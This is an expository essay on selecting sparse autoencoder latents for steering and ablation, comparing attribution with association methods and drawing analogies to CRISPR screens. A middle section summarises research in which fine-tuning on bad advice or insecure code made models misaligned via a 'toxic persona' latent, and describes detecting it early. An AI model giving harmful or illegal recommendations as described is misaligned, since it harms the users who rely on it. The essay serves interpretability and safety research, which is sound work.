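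When the steering steps were small, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly, as expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. Larger steps are a better test. At a step scaled to the latent's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly all pairs. At five times that size, the attribution was off by more than half for most pairs.

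The choice of method also affected which latents ranked highest. In 28 comparisons among latents selected by FDFI, attribution ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first 16 times, FDFI's own statistic did so three times and the probe's slope once. In another test, each method chose up to ten latents per task, and the team ablated them together on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in every combination of model and task. In most cases, they also had larger effects than sets chosen by difference in means, the usual measure in contrastive selection. Their effects were larger on average than those of FDFI's sets in three of the four models, but smaller in Gemma-2-2B.

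Attribution has an advantage in this test because it selects latents for their effect on the output, which is what the test measures. But a large effect doesn't show that a latent is about the task. Removing a latent that supports basic grammar could make many words less likely, including "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues leave open whether a latent is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but still recommend association for finding candidates.

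### Latents that respond and latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing the text that activates a latent with the text it promotes. They first find the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours when the model's final layer reads it directly, a technique called the logit lens. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure

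$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all the model's predictions, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Of 6,800 latents from two Gemma models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tended to be high in early layers, and output scores in late layers. One latent that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. A researcher who chose latents by their activating texts would have preferred the "primary" latent.

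The paper reports that dropping latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times better on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. That figure compares the new results with those in the original AxBench paper. In the team's own runs, the strictest filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and 1.2 in another (from 0.387 to 0.470). The filter also drops the concepts whose latents fail, so the remaining concepts may be easier. Asking the model in a prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

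*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and suggests adding similar latents that may be split parts of the same feature.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the OpenAI study that found the "toxic persona" latent, used both association and intervention. It began with 2.1 million latents and 44 prompts that might lead a model to express harmful intentions or recommend something illegal. The researchers measured how much each latent's activation on these prompts rose after fine-tuning, across nine models trained on obviously bad advice or insecure code. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest average increases.

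In the second stage, the researchers steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. They then tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and chose the highest that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The study then focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects.

Steering towards the toxic persona latent made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is more important because it shows that the fine-tuned models' bad behaviour partly depends on the latent, whereas adding a direction shows only that it can cause such behaviour. Steering towards the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors.

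The toxic persona latent could also serve as a warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

The ranking by activation was a poor guide to which latents had the strongest effects. The final ten had ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. None of the top nine were among them, and a cut-off at 200 would have missed six of the ten. The follow-up study, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, uses a cut-off of 200 in each domain, and people then favour latents whose labels mention jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or mockery. The 401st and 573rd latents, which the OpenAI team described as mixed fiction and first-person narrative, would probably have met neither criterion.

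The researchers chose latents and strengths by their measured effects, so the winner's curse probably inflated the reported effects of steering GPT-4o, unless they measured those effects again on new prompts. Steering with 1,000 random latents would show how unusual the ten chosen latents are. OpenAI's researchers describe their case as fairly easy, because they already knew the bad behaviour, a model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was short. In a partial test of a harder case, they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data without using the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but they did not test how to find the harmful latents in that 100 without knowing what behaviour to look for.

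### How interventions can mislead

An edit can push activations outside their normal range, where the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works. The latent that produced a fluent sentence about hair at moderate strength made the model repeat "hair" over and over at high strength. OpenAI's limit on incoherent answers catches such obvious failures, but a model can stay coherent in a state it would never reach on its own. Keeping the latent's activation within the range it reaches on real text reduces this risk.

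Edits can also have side effects, as did the cancer drug that killed even cells that lacked MELK. An SAE has far more latents than the activations have dimensions, so the latents' directions must overlap, and adding one also adds a little of others. Researchers can check for this by steering with random directions of the same length, which serve as controls, like the control guides in CRISPR screens. *High-content CRISPR activation screens identify synthetically lethal RNA-based mechanisms* measured gene expression in 20,207 cells after switching on chosen genes, and 2,660 of those cells carried guides with no target.

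Redundancy causes the opposite error, in which an important part seems to do nothing. *Genome-Wide Fitness and Expression Profiling Implicate Mga2 in Adaptation to Hydrogen Peroxide* found that the yeast genes needed to survive hydrogen peroxide were not enriched for known oxidative stress genes, perhaps because other genes can compensate when one is missing. If an SAE has split a feature into eight near-identical latents, removing one may change little. Gradients can also understate a latent's importance, because when either of two latents is enough to produce an answer, the output may barely respond to a small change in one of them.

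The solution is to remove latents in groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, while a shortlist of 200 has 19,900. The shortlist may omit some near-duplicates, so the researcher should add each shortlisted latent's closest neighbours before removing groups.

Living cells can also adapt to losing a gene. Giuliano and colleagues grew each line of MELK-free cells from a single cell, so only cells that could cope without the gene would have survived. To check this, they used a more specific drug to block MELK suddenly in normal cells, and those cells also kept growing. A network with fixed weights can't adapt this way, although later layers might still make up for a missing latent during the same run.

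Testing thousands of interventions requires the same multiple-testing corrections as any other large search. *Complementary CRISPR screen highlights the contrasting role of membrane-bound and soluble ICAM-1* required each gene to have both an FDR-corrected p-value below 0.05 and an effect above a minimum size, a rule that would also work for steering.

### What exact edits make possible

A perturbation experiment in biology compares different cells, because a biologist can't observe the same cell with and without a gene. In a network, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a latent and know that nothing else differed. Suppose ablating a latent lowers the log-probability of an answer by 0.1 on average, and this log-probability has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. A researcher comparing two separate groups of prompts would need about 1,570 in each to detect the effect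 with 80% power. If the researcher uses the same prompts in both conditions, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, about 31 prompts are enough.

The researcher also controls exactly how large the edit is and which tokens it affects, and can undo it completely. Wang and Huang note that testing every possible single DNA variant across the genome is still far off. For latents, gradients can give a first estimate of each one's effect across the whole dictionary, and the researcher can then check the few thousand most promising by removing them.

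Follow-up tests on latents are quick, so the first list of candidates can be much longer than in most gene studies. Geneticists need short lists partly because each false lead can take months of laboratory work to rule out, while a false lead among latents may take only a few runs of the model. A strict cut-off could also have excluded most of the latents that OpenAI found to have the strongest effects.
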